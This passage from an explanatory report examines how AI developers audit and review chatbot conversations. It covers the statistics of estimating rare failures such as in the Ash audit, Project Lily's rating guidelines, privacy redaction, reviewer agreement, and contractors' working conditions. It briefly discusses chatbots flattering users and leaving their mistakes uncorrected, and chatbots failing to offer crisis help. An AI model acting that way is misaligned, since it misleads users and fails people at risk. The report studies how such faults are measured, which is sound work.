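Stamatis and colleagues found no failures in the random sample of 600 conversations and conclude that failures occur in at most 0.5% of all conversations. The arithmetic is correct (the rule of three gives 3/600), but only six of the 600 conversations contained any sign of risk, so only those six tested Ash's safeguards. With no failures in six, the 95% interval for the failure rate among risk conversations runs from zero to about 46% (the rule of three is too rough for so small a number). If about 1% of conversations involve risk, a failure rate of 0.5% across all conversations would mean that half the people at risk got no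 help.

The random sample was also very likely to show no failures, whatever the judge had found. The 20,000 conversations contained at least three failures, and a random sample of 600 had about a 9% chance of including any of those three.

The paper's summary gives another failure rate, 0.38%, or three failures out of the 800 conversations the judge flagged. This rate is hard to interpret because it depends on how readily the judge flags conversations. If the team had used December's stricter threshold in both months, the judge would have flagged 482 conversations, including the same three failures, and the rate would have been 0.62% with no change in Ash's behaviour.

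Dividing the three failures by the 80 confirmed cases gives 3.75%, with a 95% interval of about 0.8% to 10.6%. This is the most useful figure for judging how well the chatbot serves as a backup when the classifier misses someone at risk. Dividing by all 20,000 conversations gives 0.015%, which is a minimum for the whole sample because it may contain failures that nobody found.

The study's methods section defines the main measure in yet another way, as the share of clinician-confirmed risk conversations that ended without crisis resources. The published counts don't allow an exact calculation, because the psychologists did not read the 456 conversations that both the judge and the classifier had flagged. Among the conversations the judge flagged, the rate was 0.56% if all 456 involved real risk and 3.75% if none did.

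Stamatis and colleagues also estimate that the 20,000 conversations contained between 3 and about 5.5 failures. They get the higher number by dividing three by 54%, the lower limit of the judge's sensitivity. This assumes that the judge detects failures as easily as other risk conversations, which seems doubtful. If a hint is obscure enough for both the chatbot and the classifier to miss, the judge could well miss it too. Without that assumption, the random sample is consistent with as many as 100 failures.

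A further check covered the 318 September conversations just below the stricter threshold, which the judge had flagged in only one or two of its four runs. None turned out to be a failure, which puts an upper limit of 0.94% on the failure rate in that group. Checking these borderline cases was sensible, because a stricter threshold would be expected to miss failures there. But the check doesn't show whether there were failures among the 9,424 September conversations that the judge never flagged.

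The audit is good evidence that Ash's classifier missed dozens of people at risk and that the chatbot usually offered them help. It is much weaker evidence about how many people got no help. The researchers acknowledge that a random sample of this size can't detect rare patterns of failure. Four of the six authors, including the lead author, work for Slingshot AI, which also helped fund a fifth author's research. Hiding the software's labels from the clinicians did protect against bias in the random sample. Outsiders can recalculate the rates from the published counts, as here, but they can't read the conversations, which the company keeps private because of what people disclosed in them.

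### Equal numbers from each side

Failures in the Ash audit were very rare, but missed cases can dominate an estimate even when the property is fairly common. Mohl and colleagues found this when they tested "scanners", LLM judges that look for flaws in benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare AI systems. The transcripts they studied recorded AI agents working on benchmark tasks such as repairing software, not conversations with users. The study's rates therefore can't be applied to chatbots, but the sampling problem is the same.

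People were to read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, where that many existed. The researchers then weighted each transcript by the number it represented. One scanner, built on GPT-5.4, produced these results:

| Flaw | Found by scanner | Missed | Unweighted sensitivity | Weighted sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model could see the answer | 52 | 10 | 84% | 70% | 58–84% |
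| Unclear answer format | 14 | 6 | 70% | 25% | 13–51% |
| Task open to guessing | 18 | 1 | 95% | 93% | 80–100% |
| Broken tools | 9 | 1 | 90% | 74% | 42–100% |

The scanner probably found about a quarter of the transcripts with unclear answer formats. It flagged 14 of the 20 that people confirmed, but reporting that unweighted 70% would have misled readers, because the six misses came from a much larger pool of unflagged transcripts. In the weighted estimate of 25%, each miss must have counted, on average, about seven times as much as each success.

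Weighting corrects the estimate but doesn't make it precise. The interval for broken tools runs from 42% to 100%, so the scanner could be missing most cases or none. Its result fell short of 100% because of a single missed transcript.

Mohl and colleagues hoped for about 100 confirmed cases to measure sensitivity well, but the table shows they got between 10 and 62 for each flaw. They calculated that if a flaw occurred in 10% of transcripts, reviewers would have to read about 1,000 random transcripts to find 100 cases. For the failure in the invented month, reviewers would have to read all million conversations.

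The sensitivities may also be somewhat too high, because the people grading these transcripts could see the scanner's output, and reading its explanation may have made them more inclined to agree with it. The clinicians who read Ash's random sample of 600 could not see the scanner's output.

### Choosing a design

If a fault affects at least one conversation in 100, a developer with time to review 1,000 conversations should draw them at random. This will give a usable estimate of how common the fault is, and reviewers may notice other problems. The flagged queue is a better place to look for rare failures that the developer wants to understand or fix. Drawing at random from the queue, instead of starting with the highest scores, also lets the developer estimate the classifier's positive predictive value without reading more conversations.

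Finding out how much the classifier misses takes much more work. If missed failures are as rare as in the invented month, reviewers would have to read about 50,000 unflagged conversations, on average, to find one. The Ash team ran a second detector and had people read the cases where it disagreed with the first. This is a good way to discover kinds of failure that the classifier misses, but it can't give a complete count because both detectors may miss some of the same failures.

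Suppose a developer wants to check whether a fix has worked, and the fix has halved the failure rate from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by random sampling, reviewers would have to read about 470,000 conversations from before the fix and another 470,000 from after it. If they instead read the whole flagged queue in both months, about 5,000 conversations each time, confirmed failures would drop from about 80 to 40, a change too large to attribute to chance.

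That shortcut works only if the classifier's sensitivity stays the same, so the developer must not retrain the classifier or move its threshold between the two months. The fix could also affect sensitivity. If it changes the wording of the chatbot's replies, a classifier that reads those replies may miss failures it would previously have flagged. A classifier that scores only what users write is safer, as long as users don't change how they write.

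## What do reviewers see, and what are they told to judge?

What a developer learns from a sampled conversation also depends on how much of it reviewers can see and what they are told to judge. In the best-documented case, Project Lily, Cox saw the programme's instruction guides, Slack channels and rating system, and several real prompts. He quotes none of the prompts, to protect his sources, so outsiders can't judge how typical they were.

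### One task in Project Lily

A reviewer chooses a task from a dashboard and sees a real prompt from a ChatGPT user, sometimes with the whole conversation. The dashboard doesn't show the username. A "user memories summary" sometimes appears above the prompt. It describes what the user has used ChatGPT for and may mention where they live.

Reviewers choose their tasks, and if they can see a task's topic or length in advance, they may avoid the long or unpleasant ones. The rated conversations would then not be a random sample, even if OpenAI had filled the queue at random. It isn't clear how much reviewers see before they choose.

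For example, a man might ask for a text message to his sister, who borrowed £2,000 for a van and now avoids the subject. He wants a message that won't start a fight. The memories summary mentions that he lives in Leeds and has been applying for jobs. The reviewer reads both and writes down what the man seems to want, perhaps a short, friendly message that proposes a repayment plan.

The reviewer then sees several candidate replies from ChatGPT. One praises the man's emotional maturity before getting to the message. Another opens with "I know what that's like". A third contains a usable message with five emojis, and a fourth contains only the message and an offer to make it firmer. The reviewer critiques the replies and rates them on a scale that, as Cox reported, runs from one to seven.

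Reviewers' written summaries of what the user wants help explain their disagreements. A second reviewer might think the man mainly wants to keep the peace and would rather not mention the money yet. That reviewer would prefer a different reply. OpenAI could see from the summaries that the two reviewers had understood the request differently, whereas the scores alone would show only that they disagreed.

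It isn't clear how OpenAI uses Lily's scores in training. When OpenAI built InstructGPT, contractors also rated answers from one to seven, but the company used their rankings to train the reward model, a separate model that learns to predict which answers people prefer. Rankings avoid the problem that some reviewers score more strictly than others. If a strict reviewer gives two replies 4 and 2 and a lenient one gives them 6 and 4, they disagree about both scores but agree on which reply is better.

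A ranking of four replies gives six pairs to learn from. For each pair, the reward model gives the replies scores *a* and *b*, and these imply a probability that a person would prefer the first reply:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

Equal scores imply a 50% chance that a reviewer will prefer either reply, and a lead of one point implies about a 73% chance that the reviewer will prefer the higher-scoring one. Training adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities fit the reviewers' choices as closely as possible. The model can therefore learn preferences that nobody wrote into the guide. If reviewers tend to favour replies that end with an offer of more help, it will probably learn to give such replies higher scores.

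### Flattery, warmth and facts

In one of the guides, OpenAI describes an excellent reply as one that understands the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Under the more specific rules reported in Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, reviewers check replies for flattery, a patronising tone, too many emojis and too much "AI-speak", presumably the stock phrases that people associate with chatbots.

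OpenAI also wants ChatGPT to stop presenting itself as a person. A reply may include "I found some information", but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like". The difference seems to be whether the statement could be true of software.

A reviewer can apply most of these rules just by reading the reply. Checking facts takes knowledge or research, and Tom's Hardware reports that Lily's reviewers flag only obvious errors, even though the guide makes accuracy part of an excellent reply. If the woman who asked about alcohol and her medicine had used ChatGPT, a reviewer who didn't know the drug might have given a fluent but wrong answer six out of seven. Tom's Hardware infers that at least one other team checks accuracy, which is plausible.

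The lack of fact-checking also limits what the rules on flattery can achieve. Suppose a tenant wrongly believes that her landlord must give her a year's notice, and she asks for a letter that says so. One reply calls her a brilliant advocate and then writes the letter. Another writes the same letter in a restrained, professional tone. Both leave her mistake uncorrected, which is the more harmful part of sycophancy, but a reviewer who doesn't know housing law will mark down only the first. Lily's ratings could therefore make ChatGPT sound less flattering without making it more likely to correct people.

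Some of the rules can conflict. If a user writes that his father has died, a reply that claims to know the feeling breaks the rule on human-like claims, but a businesslike reply may not be "appropriately warm". Reviewers have to decide what balance between the two is right, and they won't all agree. One contractor told Cox that the guidelines change often and have at times contradicted one another. That is one person's complaint, but a company that keeps finding new faults in its chatbot would probably keep revising its rules.

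Changes to the guidelines make scores hard to compare over time. If the average rating falls from 5.2 in May to 4.6 in June, and OpenAI tightened the rule on emojis in between, the replies may be no worse. A developer can check by having reviewers rate some of the May replies again under the June rules. If those replies also average 4.6, the new rules account for the whole fall. A reward model trained on ratings from both months would also learn from two different standards.

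### Guidelines on other projects

Other developers' instructions vary in how much knowledge they require of reviewers. Google expects its Gemini reviewers to judge accuracy. Raters at GlobalLogic, a contractor that works on Gemini, could at first skip prompts they lacked the expertise to judge. TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that the raters had been told to stop skipping such prompts.

If raters skip every question about heart medication, the developer gets no ratings on a subject where mistakes are dangerous, but raters who judge the replies without knowing the subject may reward the one that sounds most confident. The best solution is to send each prompt to someone who knows the subject, but this takes longer and requires specialists.

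Other companies' rules also cover tone. Business Insider has reported that contractors on projects at Google and Meta worked under guidelines to mark down "preachy" replies. Preachiness is the opposite fault from flattery. If a man asks how much he can drink before a wedding speech, a preachy reply lectures him about alcohol, while a flattering one assures him that he'll speak well however much he drinks. Rules against only one of these faults could push a model towards the other.

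When contractors labelled training data for OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the instructions put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A detailed answer to a dangerous request could therefore be rated well under the first set of instructions and badly under the second, so a percentage of "good" replies means little unless the reader knows which instructions the raters had.

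Some of these rules apply to real conversations, and others may apply only to tests. Lily's reviewers read real prompts, as did the Meta contractors whose accounts appear below. InstructGPT's contractors worked on real prompts and on prompts written for the project. It isn't clear whether the prompts came from users in GlobalLogic's case or in the projects with rules on preachiness.

The writer of a test prompt knows its purpose and can write down in advance what a good reply should contain. The reviewer of a real prompt has to infer its purpose from the text, which is why Lily includes a separate stage for this. Test prompts also seldom contain a stranger's phone number, so the instructions for them may not cover privacy.

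### Why removing the username is not enough

Lily's reviewers don't see usernames, but de-linking a conversation in this way doesn't make the user anonymous. Suppose a woman doesn't give her name but mentions that she is 34, works as a nurse and lives in a town of 20,000 people. About 10,000 residents are female, and perhaps one in 80 of those is 34, which leaves 125. If one in 50 of them is a nurse, the details together fit two or three people.

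A memories summary makes this easier because it combines details from different conversations. The woman may have mentioned her town in March when she asked about schools, and her job in May when she asked about a night shift. If she asks about a miscarriage in June, the prompt may contain neither detail, but the reviewer could see both in the summary above it. De-linking is supposed to prevent people from connecting a conversation with the rest of someone's life, and the summary partly undoes this.

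OpenAI probably includes the user's memories because ChatGPT can draw on them in its replies, and a reviewer who can't see them can't tell whether it used them well. For example, a roast chicken recipe is a good reply to a request for a Sunday lunch idea, unless the user said last month that she was vegetarian.

### What the Privacy Filter can miss

Before contractors see a conversation, OpenAI runs it through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model meant to remove details such as names, addresses, email addresses and phone numbers. On its page about the model, OpenAI acknowledges that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous private references. It can also remove too much or too little when it has little context, especially in short texts.

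The message "Is Jordan safe?" could be about travel to a country or a worry about someone's son. If the filter treats Jordan as a person, it will remove the one word the reviewer needs to understand a question about travel. It may leave the son's name in the text if it treats Jordan as a country. In a longer conversation, a mention of flights or school would help show which meaning is right.

Other details are hard to recognise however long the conversation is. OpenAI told Cox that the filter may miss "content with personal significance in context". A family nickname, for example, doesn't look like a name. "The man who won the baking competition" contains no standard identifier, but people in his village would know who he was.

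A single accuracy figure can make such a filter seem more protective than it is. Suppose the filter removes 98% of identifying details, and each miss is independent of the others. If a conversation contains ten such details, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. In a batch with 100,000 identifying details, about 2,000 will remain. The figure also depends on the test, since a filter that does well on neatly written forms may do much worse on slang, misspellings or a mixture of languages. OpenAI uses "a version of" the model on ChatGPT conversations, so results for the published model may not apply to the one that protects Lily's prompts.

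Pictures need separate treatment because removing names from text does not hide faces in photographs. Contractors also review images that people upload to Microsoft's Copilot, according to the news site 404 Media, which cites an internal document.

OpenAI has a second safeguard for when the filter fails. It tells reviewers to escalate tasks that contain personal information or "potential safety concerns", according to an instruction guide that Cox saw. Escalation can keep an address from reaching further reviewers or ending up in training data, but the first reviewer still has to read the address to report it.

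The same rule means improvement reviewers also do a little safety review. A contractor rating replies for tone might come across a suicide plan that no classifier flagged, and can escalate it. It isn't clear what happens to a task after a reviewer escalates it. If it leaves the rating queue, OpenAI will collect fewer ratings on conversations about crises, where tone matters a great deal.

### What Meta's contractors saw

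Workers on Meta's projects have described much more exposure to personal data. *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users' Personal Data, Including Selfies* (Shibu, 2025) summarises Business Insider's interviews with four of them. All four repeatedly saw chats containing personal data such as users' names, phone numbers, email addresses, genders and hobbies. One saw personal information in more than half of the thousands of chats they reviewed each week. Two others saw selfies from users in the United States and India.

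In some cases users had typed the personal details themselves, which Meta's privacy policy warns them not to do. In others, Meta had placed the personal data beside the chat history. Redacting the chat text could have removed at least some of the details that users typed, but it would not have affected the data that Meta supplied.

Meta's response may explain why it did so. In a statement quoted in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025), the company acknowledged that contractors on "AI personalization" projects may see certain personal information. To judge whether a reply suits a particular user, a reviewer needs to know something about that user, as with Lily's memories summaries. Meta also said that it intentionally limits what contractors see and tells them how to handle personal information they come across.

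These accounts are good evidence that personal data reached contractors, especially as Meta did not dispute this in its statement, but weak evidence of how often it happened. One worker's estimate of more than half can't be applied to all of Meta's reviewed chats, because that worker may have been on a project where Meta attached such data on purpose. It is also unclear what the worker counted. A first name at the end of a message and a phone number are both personal information, but a phone number is much easier to misuse.

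The comparison with other companies is a little stronger, because two of the four had also worked for other clients and found personal information more common in Meta's tasks. But they could compare only the projects they had worked on, and the other clients' projects may have involved more prompts written for testing.

Having any procedure is an improvement on some earlier practice. In 2019 the Guardian reported that Apple's contractors regularly heard very sensitive recordings from users of its voice assistant, Siri. Smith recalls that the company had "no specific procedures to deal with sensitive recordings" at the time.

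### What redaction takes away from the reviewer

Removing personal details can make a reply harder to judge. Suppose a user writes, "I'm 71, I live in Ohio, and my landlord has given me until Friday to leave", and the filter removes the age, the state and the day. The reviewer can still judge the tone, but eviction law differs by state, so even a housing lawyer couldn't tell whether the advice was right.

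The loss may be worse in safety review, where a specific plan is usually more worrying than a vague one. "I'm going to [place] on [date] to find [name]" could describe a threat or a reunion. A reviewer deciding whether someone is in danger needs the details that a filter would remove. To call the police, the developer would also need to know who the user is. De-linking and heavy redaction therefore suit improvement review much better than safety review.

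Developers can preserve more of a conversation's meaning by choosing a filter's replacements carefully. If the filter turns every name into "[name]", a story about a quarrel between a mother and two sisters becomes impossible to follow. Numbered labels, such as "[person 1]" and "[person 2]", let reviewers tell the people apart. A filter can also replace a detail with a broader one, such as "aged 70 to 79" for 71 or "a town in northern England" for Leeds. But the extra information in both kinds of replacement also makes it easier for a reader to work out who the user is.

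If ChatGPT wrote the candidate replies from the original prompt, they may repeat details that the filter removed, so they need redacting too. If it wrote them from the redacted prompt, reviewers are rating answers to a message the user didn't send. For example, the model might ask which state the user lives in, which is a sensible reply to the redacted message but would annoy a user who had just mentioned Ohio.

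Redaction can mislead a reviewer who doesn't know where the gaps are. If a filter deletes a user's mention of Ohio without leaving a label, a correct reply about Ohio law may look as though the chatbot made up the state. The reviewer may mark the reply down, and training on that rating would make the model less likely to use information that its users provide.

### When two reviewers disagree

Reviewers often reach different judgements even when they can see the whole conversation. Developers can measure this by having two people judge the same conversations without seeing each other's answers. The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the share of conversations on which the two agree, but it can be very misleading when they are looking for something rare.

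Suppose Anna and Ben each read the same 1,000 chats and flag the ones in which the chatbot gave harmful advice. Each flags 20, but they have only ten in common.

| | Ben flags | Ben doesn't flag |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna flags** | 10 | 10 |
| **Anna doesn't flag** | 10 | 970 |

Anna and Ben agree on 980 of the 1,000 chats, or 98%, but nearly all of that agreement comes from harmless chats. Ben flagged only half of the chats that Anna flagged.

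A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck. If Anna and Ben had each flagged 20 chats at random, both would flag a given chat with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and neither would flag it with probability 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604. They would therefore agree on about 96.1% of chats without reading any of them. Kappa compares the agreement they achieved beyond that level with the most they could have achieved:

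kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For Anna and Ben, kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608), or 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If Anna and Ben had each flagged half the chats, the same 98% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.96.

This makes a raw percentage, such as the 97% agreement among the clinicians in the Ash audit, hard to interpret without knowing how often each person flagged something.

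On a scale from one to seven, ordinary kappa treats scores of 5 and 6 as a complete disagreement, the same as 1 and 7. Weighted kappa corrects for this by giving partial credit when scores are close. In a common version, the penalty grows with the square of the distance between the scores, so a one-point gap counts for a thirty-sixth as much as a six-point gap.

### How much reviewers agree in practice

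InstructGPT's contractors judged which of two answers was better. Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ignoring ties, chance agreement would be 50%, which gives a kappa of about 0.45. The disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was careless, because OpenAI had chosen these contractors with a screening test and the difference between two competent answers is often a matter of taste.

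For its October 2025 work on sensitive conversations, OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 model responses involving serious mental health situations. They judged each response desirable or undesirable, and agreement among them ranged from 71% to 77%. OpenAI described this reliability as fair and acknowledged that experts sometimes disagree about the best response.

How good 71% to 77% agreement is depends on how many responses the clinicians marked as undesirable. If each clinician marked half of them, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each marked only a fifth, chance alone would give 68% agreement, so 71% would be little better than chance, and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28.

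Some of this disagreement probably reflects real differences in professional opinion. One clinician may want the chatbot to give a crisis line at the first hint of despair. Another may think this makes people feel dismissed, and prefer that it ask what has happened. More training in the guidelines would make their answers more alike, but only by having both clinicians apply one of these opinions. The rate of "undesirable" replies would then measure how well the chatbot follows that opinion.

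High agreement doesn't show that reviewers are right, either. If neither Anna nor Ben knows that a medicine is dangerous with alcohol, they will agree that a reply recommending a glass of wine is fine. Having three reviewers vote helps with careless mistakes. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. Voting helps much less when reviewers make the same mistake for the same reason, such as a gap in the guide.

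### What disagreement does to a reported rate

Anna and Ben would each report that the chatbot gave harmful advice in 2% of chats, and a developer that compared only those totals would think they agreed. The rate would be 1% if the developer counted only the chats that both of them flagged, and 3% if it counted every chat that either of them flagged. A third reader who settled the 20 disputed cases could put it anywhere from 1% to 3%. So the developer could triple the reported rate by changing how it handles disputes, even if Anna's and Ben's judgments stayed the same.

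The true rate could be higher still. Ben flagged half of the chats that Anna flagged. If every flag is correct and the two reviewers miss cases independently, this suggests that he finds about half of all harmful chats. His 20 flags would then imply a total of about 40, or 4%, including ten that neither reviewer noticed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. The total will be more than 40 if some harmful chats are so subtle that both reviewers tend to miss them.

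Reading more chats reduces sampling error but not disagreement between reviewers. If Anna and Ben each read 100,000 chats and still flagged 2% of them, the 95% confidence interval would shrink from 1.2–3.1% to 1.9–2.1%. But the result would still be 1% if only chats flagged by both were counted, and 3% if chats flagged by either were counted. A published rate with a narrow confidence interval can therefore look far more certain than it is.

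Comparisons between two models are more reliable if the same people judge both under the same guide and don't know which model wrote which reply, because a strict reviewer will be strict with both. Reviewers' mistakes still tend to make a real improvement look smaller. Suppose an update halves the share of bad replies from 20% to 10%, and reviewers catch 80% of bad replies but also wrongly mark 10% of good ones. They'll report a fall from 24% to 17%, a reduction of 29% when the true one is 50%.

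A developer can measure how much its reviewers disagree without having every chat read twice. Ben can read the 20 chats Anna flagged and a random sample of the rest, without seeing her labels, and the results can be weighted like those of any other stratified sample. The chats they disagree on are also worth discussing, since a rule they interpret differently probably needs rewriting.

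## Who are the reviewers, and under what conditions do they work?

Project Lily reviewers read ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. Crossing Hurdles, a recruitment firm, finds some of the reviewers, and Mercor, which supplies AI developers with contract workers, handles their pay, as Cox reported. According to The Insider, a Russian news site, Mercor also organises the work. It isn't clear which company decides to drop a reviewer.

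Other developers use similar chains. The Meta contractors who saw users' names and selfies came through Scale AI's platform Outlier and its competitor Alignerr. For Gemini, Google uses Hitachi's outsourcing company GlobalLogic, which employs some raters directly and gets others from subcontractors. GlobalLogic had long supplied "generalist raters" to check Google's search results, and in 2023 it added "super raters" for AI products, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. The total number of such workers isn't public, but The Nation (2025) quotes an estimate of up to 12,000 for Google alone, across seven to ten contractors.

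The clearest account of who does what in such a chain is an old one, *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), which describes work on Gemini's predecessor, Bard. Contractors from Appen and Accenture followed detailed instructions for Google's AI work but had never heard from Google directly about it. They could reach Google only through a comments box on each task. Appen reviewed their performance and dismissed them.

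Google told Alba that it "is simply not the employer of any of these workers" and that its suppliers set their pay, hours and tasks. HR Grapevine (2025) reported that Google gave much the same answer about GlobalLogic two years later. Google may be right about the contracts, but the developer still decides how much reviewing to buy, and a supplier can't keep people on a project its client has ended. OpenAI told AFP (2025) that it takes appropriate action when suppliers breach its contractual terms.

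### Which workers read real conversations

News stories about "AI trainers" often group people who read strangers' chats with people who have never seen one. Lily's reviewers and the Meta contractors read real conversations, and GlobalLogic's raters may too. Accenture's workers on Bard mostly wrote replies themselves, from computer code to a poem about dragons in Shakespeare's style. Appen's raters compared pairs of answers without knowing where the answers came from. Workers began receiving AI tasks in January 2023, before the public could use Bard, so the first tasks can't have come from Bard's users.

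In the best-known case, Time reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned $2 an hour labelling toxic text for OpenAI to help make ChatGPT less toxic. This is also the case least like conversation review. ChatGPT had been public for only about two months, so little if any of the text can have come from its users.

Conditions on these other projects are still relevant because the same companies often recruit for several kinds of work. But a lawsuit about violent prompts in a training project, for example, isn't evidence of what users write to chatbots.

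### Pay and deadlines

The Communications Workers of America, a union, and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15. The union's report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, covers many kinds of work, including rating search results. The information on GlobalLogic comes from Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army*, which summarises an investigation the Guardian published in September 2025. The figures for Outlier come from Cook's *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour*, which draws on the news site Rest of World.

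| Workers | Place and date | Material | Pay per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Lily | North America, 2026 | Users' conversations | Over $50 | Cox |
| Outlier, Tagalog | Philippines, 2026 | Unclear | Up to $7.50 | Cook |
| Outlier, Swahili | Tanzania, 2026 | Unclear | Up to $12.50 | Cook |
| GlobalLogic raters | US, 2025 | Unclear | $16 to $21 | Tangermann |
| Data workers in the union's survey | US, 2025 | Many kinds | $15 (median) | Communications Workers of America |
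| Bard contractors | US, 2023 | Invented or unclear | From $14 | Alba |
| Labellers for OpenAI | Kenya, before 2023 | Toxic text | $2 | Alba |

Lily's rate comes from a single contractor. The pay gap between countries is also harder to measure than Cook's headline suggests. The headline compares $7.50 for work in Tagalog with $180 for an American doctor and describes both as the same work, but Outlier is presumably paying the doctor for medical knowledge. It would be fairer to compare Tagalog raters in Manila with Tagalog raters in California.

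Hourly rates also overstate earnings when workers aren't paid for time spent waiting for tasks. Two-thirds of the workers in the union's survey waited at their computers for at least three hours a week, a quarter waited for more than eight, and only 30% were on projects that paid for this time. The median worker had 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $435 at $15 an hour. Eight unpaid hours of waiting would reduce the effective rate to about $11.75.

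Work at Mercor also seems to be irregular. Moneywise's *'Workers are treated like cattle'* cites a Bloomberg figure that Mercor pays contractors more than $2 million a day. Mercor reportedly uses 30,000 people, so the average is about $67 each per day, or little more than an hour's work at Lily's rate.

There is no record of a time limit for Lily's tasks. Some Bard contractors had as little as three minutes to audit an answer, and at $14 an hour, a three-minute audit cost about 70 cents in wages. One of them, Ed Stackhouse, told Alba that software flagged people for working too slowly, which Google disputed.

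In a 2025 suit against Scale AI, a former worker alleges that employees earned nothing for time beyond a task's allotment, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit*. Under such a rule, a ten-minute task at $25 an hour pays $4.17 however long it takes, so a reviewer who spends another five minutes checking a drug interaction earns $16.67 an hour. Scale replied that its teams work hard to ensure fair pay.

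A researcher who interviewed Outlier's workers found that Outlier had offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*. Someone working 12 of those hours would have 3.6 minutes per task. That may be enough to label a picture, but it's very little time to read a long conversation and compare four replies.

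### Monitoring and the Mercor breach

In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. It alleges that Scale's Outlier platform monitors its more than 900,000 freelancers with up to 19 trackers, which record their keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. The research collective DiPLab found that someone could turn the resulting file into a video of the whole work session. Workers also have to submit identity documents and a video of their face, and noyb considers the repeated checks a breach of EU rules on biometric data.

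Scale called the claims unfounded, according to The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*. It said it uses standard tools to verify identity, prevent fraud and protect confidential projects, and that workers consent to them. On certain projects a separate tool records screen activity, but workers opt in and switch it on themselves. EU law requires consent to be freely given, so the workers' consent may not be valid if refusing means losing the work.

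Monitoring can affect users as well as workers, because a screenshot or session recording will include any user conversation the reviewer has open. The staffing company may then hold a copy that the developer's deletion schedule doesn't cover. The complaints against Scale don't allege that this has happened, but some monitoring data has leaked from another company.

In spring 2026 Mercor suffered a data breach, which it linked to an exploit involving the open-source project LiteLLM. Futurism reported that journalists saw a sample of the allegedly stolen data, including Slack material and videos that seemed to show workers talking to Mercor's AI systems. By 23 April the company faced at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed recordings of job interviews, facial biometric data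 and screenshots of contractors' computers, and that Mercor monitored those computers and shared the data with clients.

Mercor strongly disputes what it calls speculative claims, and says it takes privacy seriously and complied with the law. If the allegations are true, some of the harm could be permanent, because workers can't change their faces the way they can change a stolen password. Meta told the Wall Street Journal that it had paused its work with Mercor, and Cox later reported that Meta had ended the relationship. He also reported that the breach was unrelated to OpenAI's use of Mercor for Lily. So there is no sign that ChatGPT conversations leaked, though reviewed conversations could leak through screenshots like those alleged.

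### Distressing material and secrecy

More than 100 people joined a suit against Scale AI in January 2025 over the material they had to read and view. They describe text and images about suicide, bestiality and violence against women and children, and some say they developed post-traumatic stress disorder. According to Inc.'s *Scale AI Sued For Subjecting Contract Workers to 'Depraved' Content*, they also say they never received the counselling they were promised. Scale answered that training models to prevent harmful content is critical to safety, and that it doesn't take on projects that may include child sexual abuse material. The complaint concerns training projects in which workers often helped a model respond to violent requests, but it doesn't establish that those requests came from users.

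Google's contractors made similar complaints. Tangermann reports that one GlobalLogic rater said she had no warning that her job would involve distressing content. Appen and Accenture staff told Alba they had come across war footage, bestiality and child pornography in their routine work on Google's products. Most had little support beyond a telephone counselling line. Accenture briefly moved its Bard writers to obscene and graphic prompts. One of them complained to the personnel department, and the project ended abruptly for the American team, though some of their counterparts in Manila kept working on Bard.

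How often a reviewer sees such material depends on how the developer picks the sample. At the rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, someone who reads 100 random messages a day would see signs of suicidal thoughts or intent about once every 20 working days. If a tenth of the conversations in a safety queue were true cases, someone who reads 100 conversations a day from that queue would see about ten. Safety reviewers therefore probably need much more support than improvement reviewers, but nearly all public accounts of working conditions come from people who train or rate models.

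Confidentiality agreements make these conditions hard to check. The Communications Workers of America wants data workers to be able to organise without fear of violating restrictive agreements, and several of the contractors who spoke to Alba withheld their names because they feared losing their jobs. Some secrecy protects users, since a reviewer shouldn't be free to tell friends about a stranger's miscarriage. But an agreement can keep users' conversations confidential and still let reviewers discuss their pay, deadlines or lack of counselling.

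### Sudden endings and employment status

Work can stop with little notice. Vermes, in *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People*, describes a woman with a doctorate who took a job through Mercor at $55 an hour, far more than she earned as a cashier and substitute teacher. About two weeks after her first project began, a group message announced that the contract was ending. Outlier's terms let it deactivate an account without notice and for any reason, and withhold some or all of a worker's earnings if it decides that the worker broke its rules. Bitter (2026), in *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours*, also reports chaotic scheduling and opaque dismissals.

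In 2025, GlobalLogic dismissed more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI (AFP's figure is almost 250), after several had complained about pay and conditions. Ricardo Levario, one of the organisers, had already lost his job. He alleged in a complaint, reported by Fortune (2025), that GlobalLogic fired him for raising concerns about pay and that his firing discouraged colleagues from speaking up. Two other workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects employees' right to organise. The timing makes retaliation plausible but doesn't prove it. GlobalLogic declined to comment to HR Grapevine.

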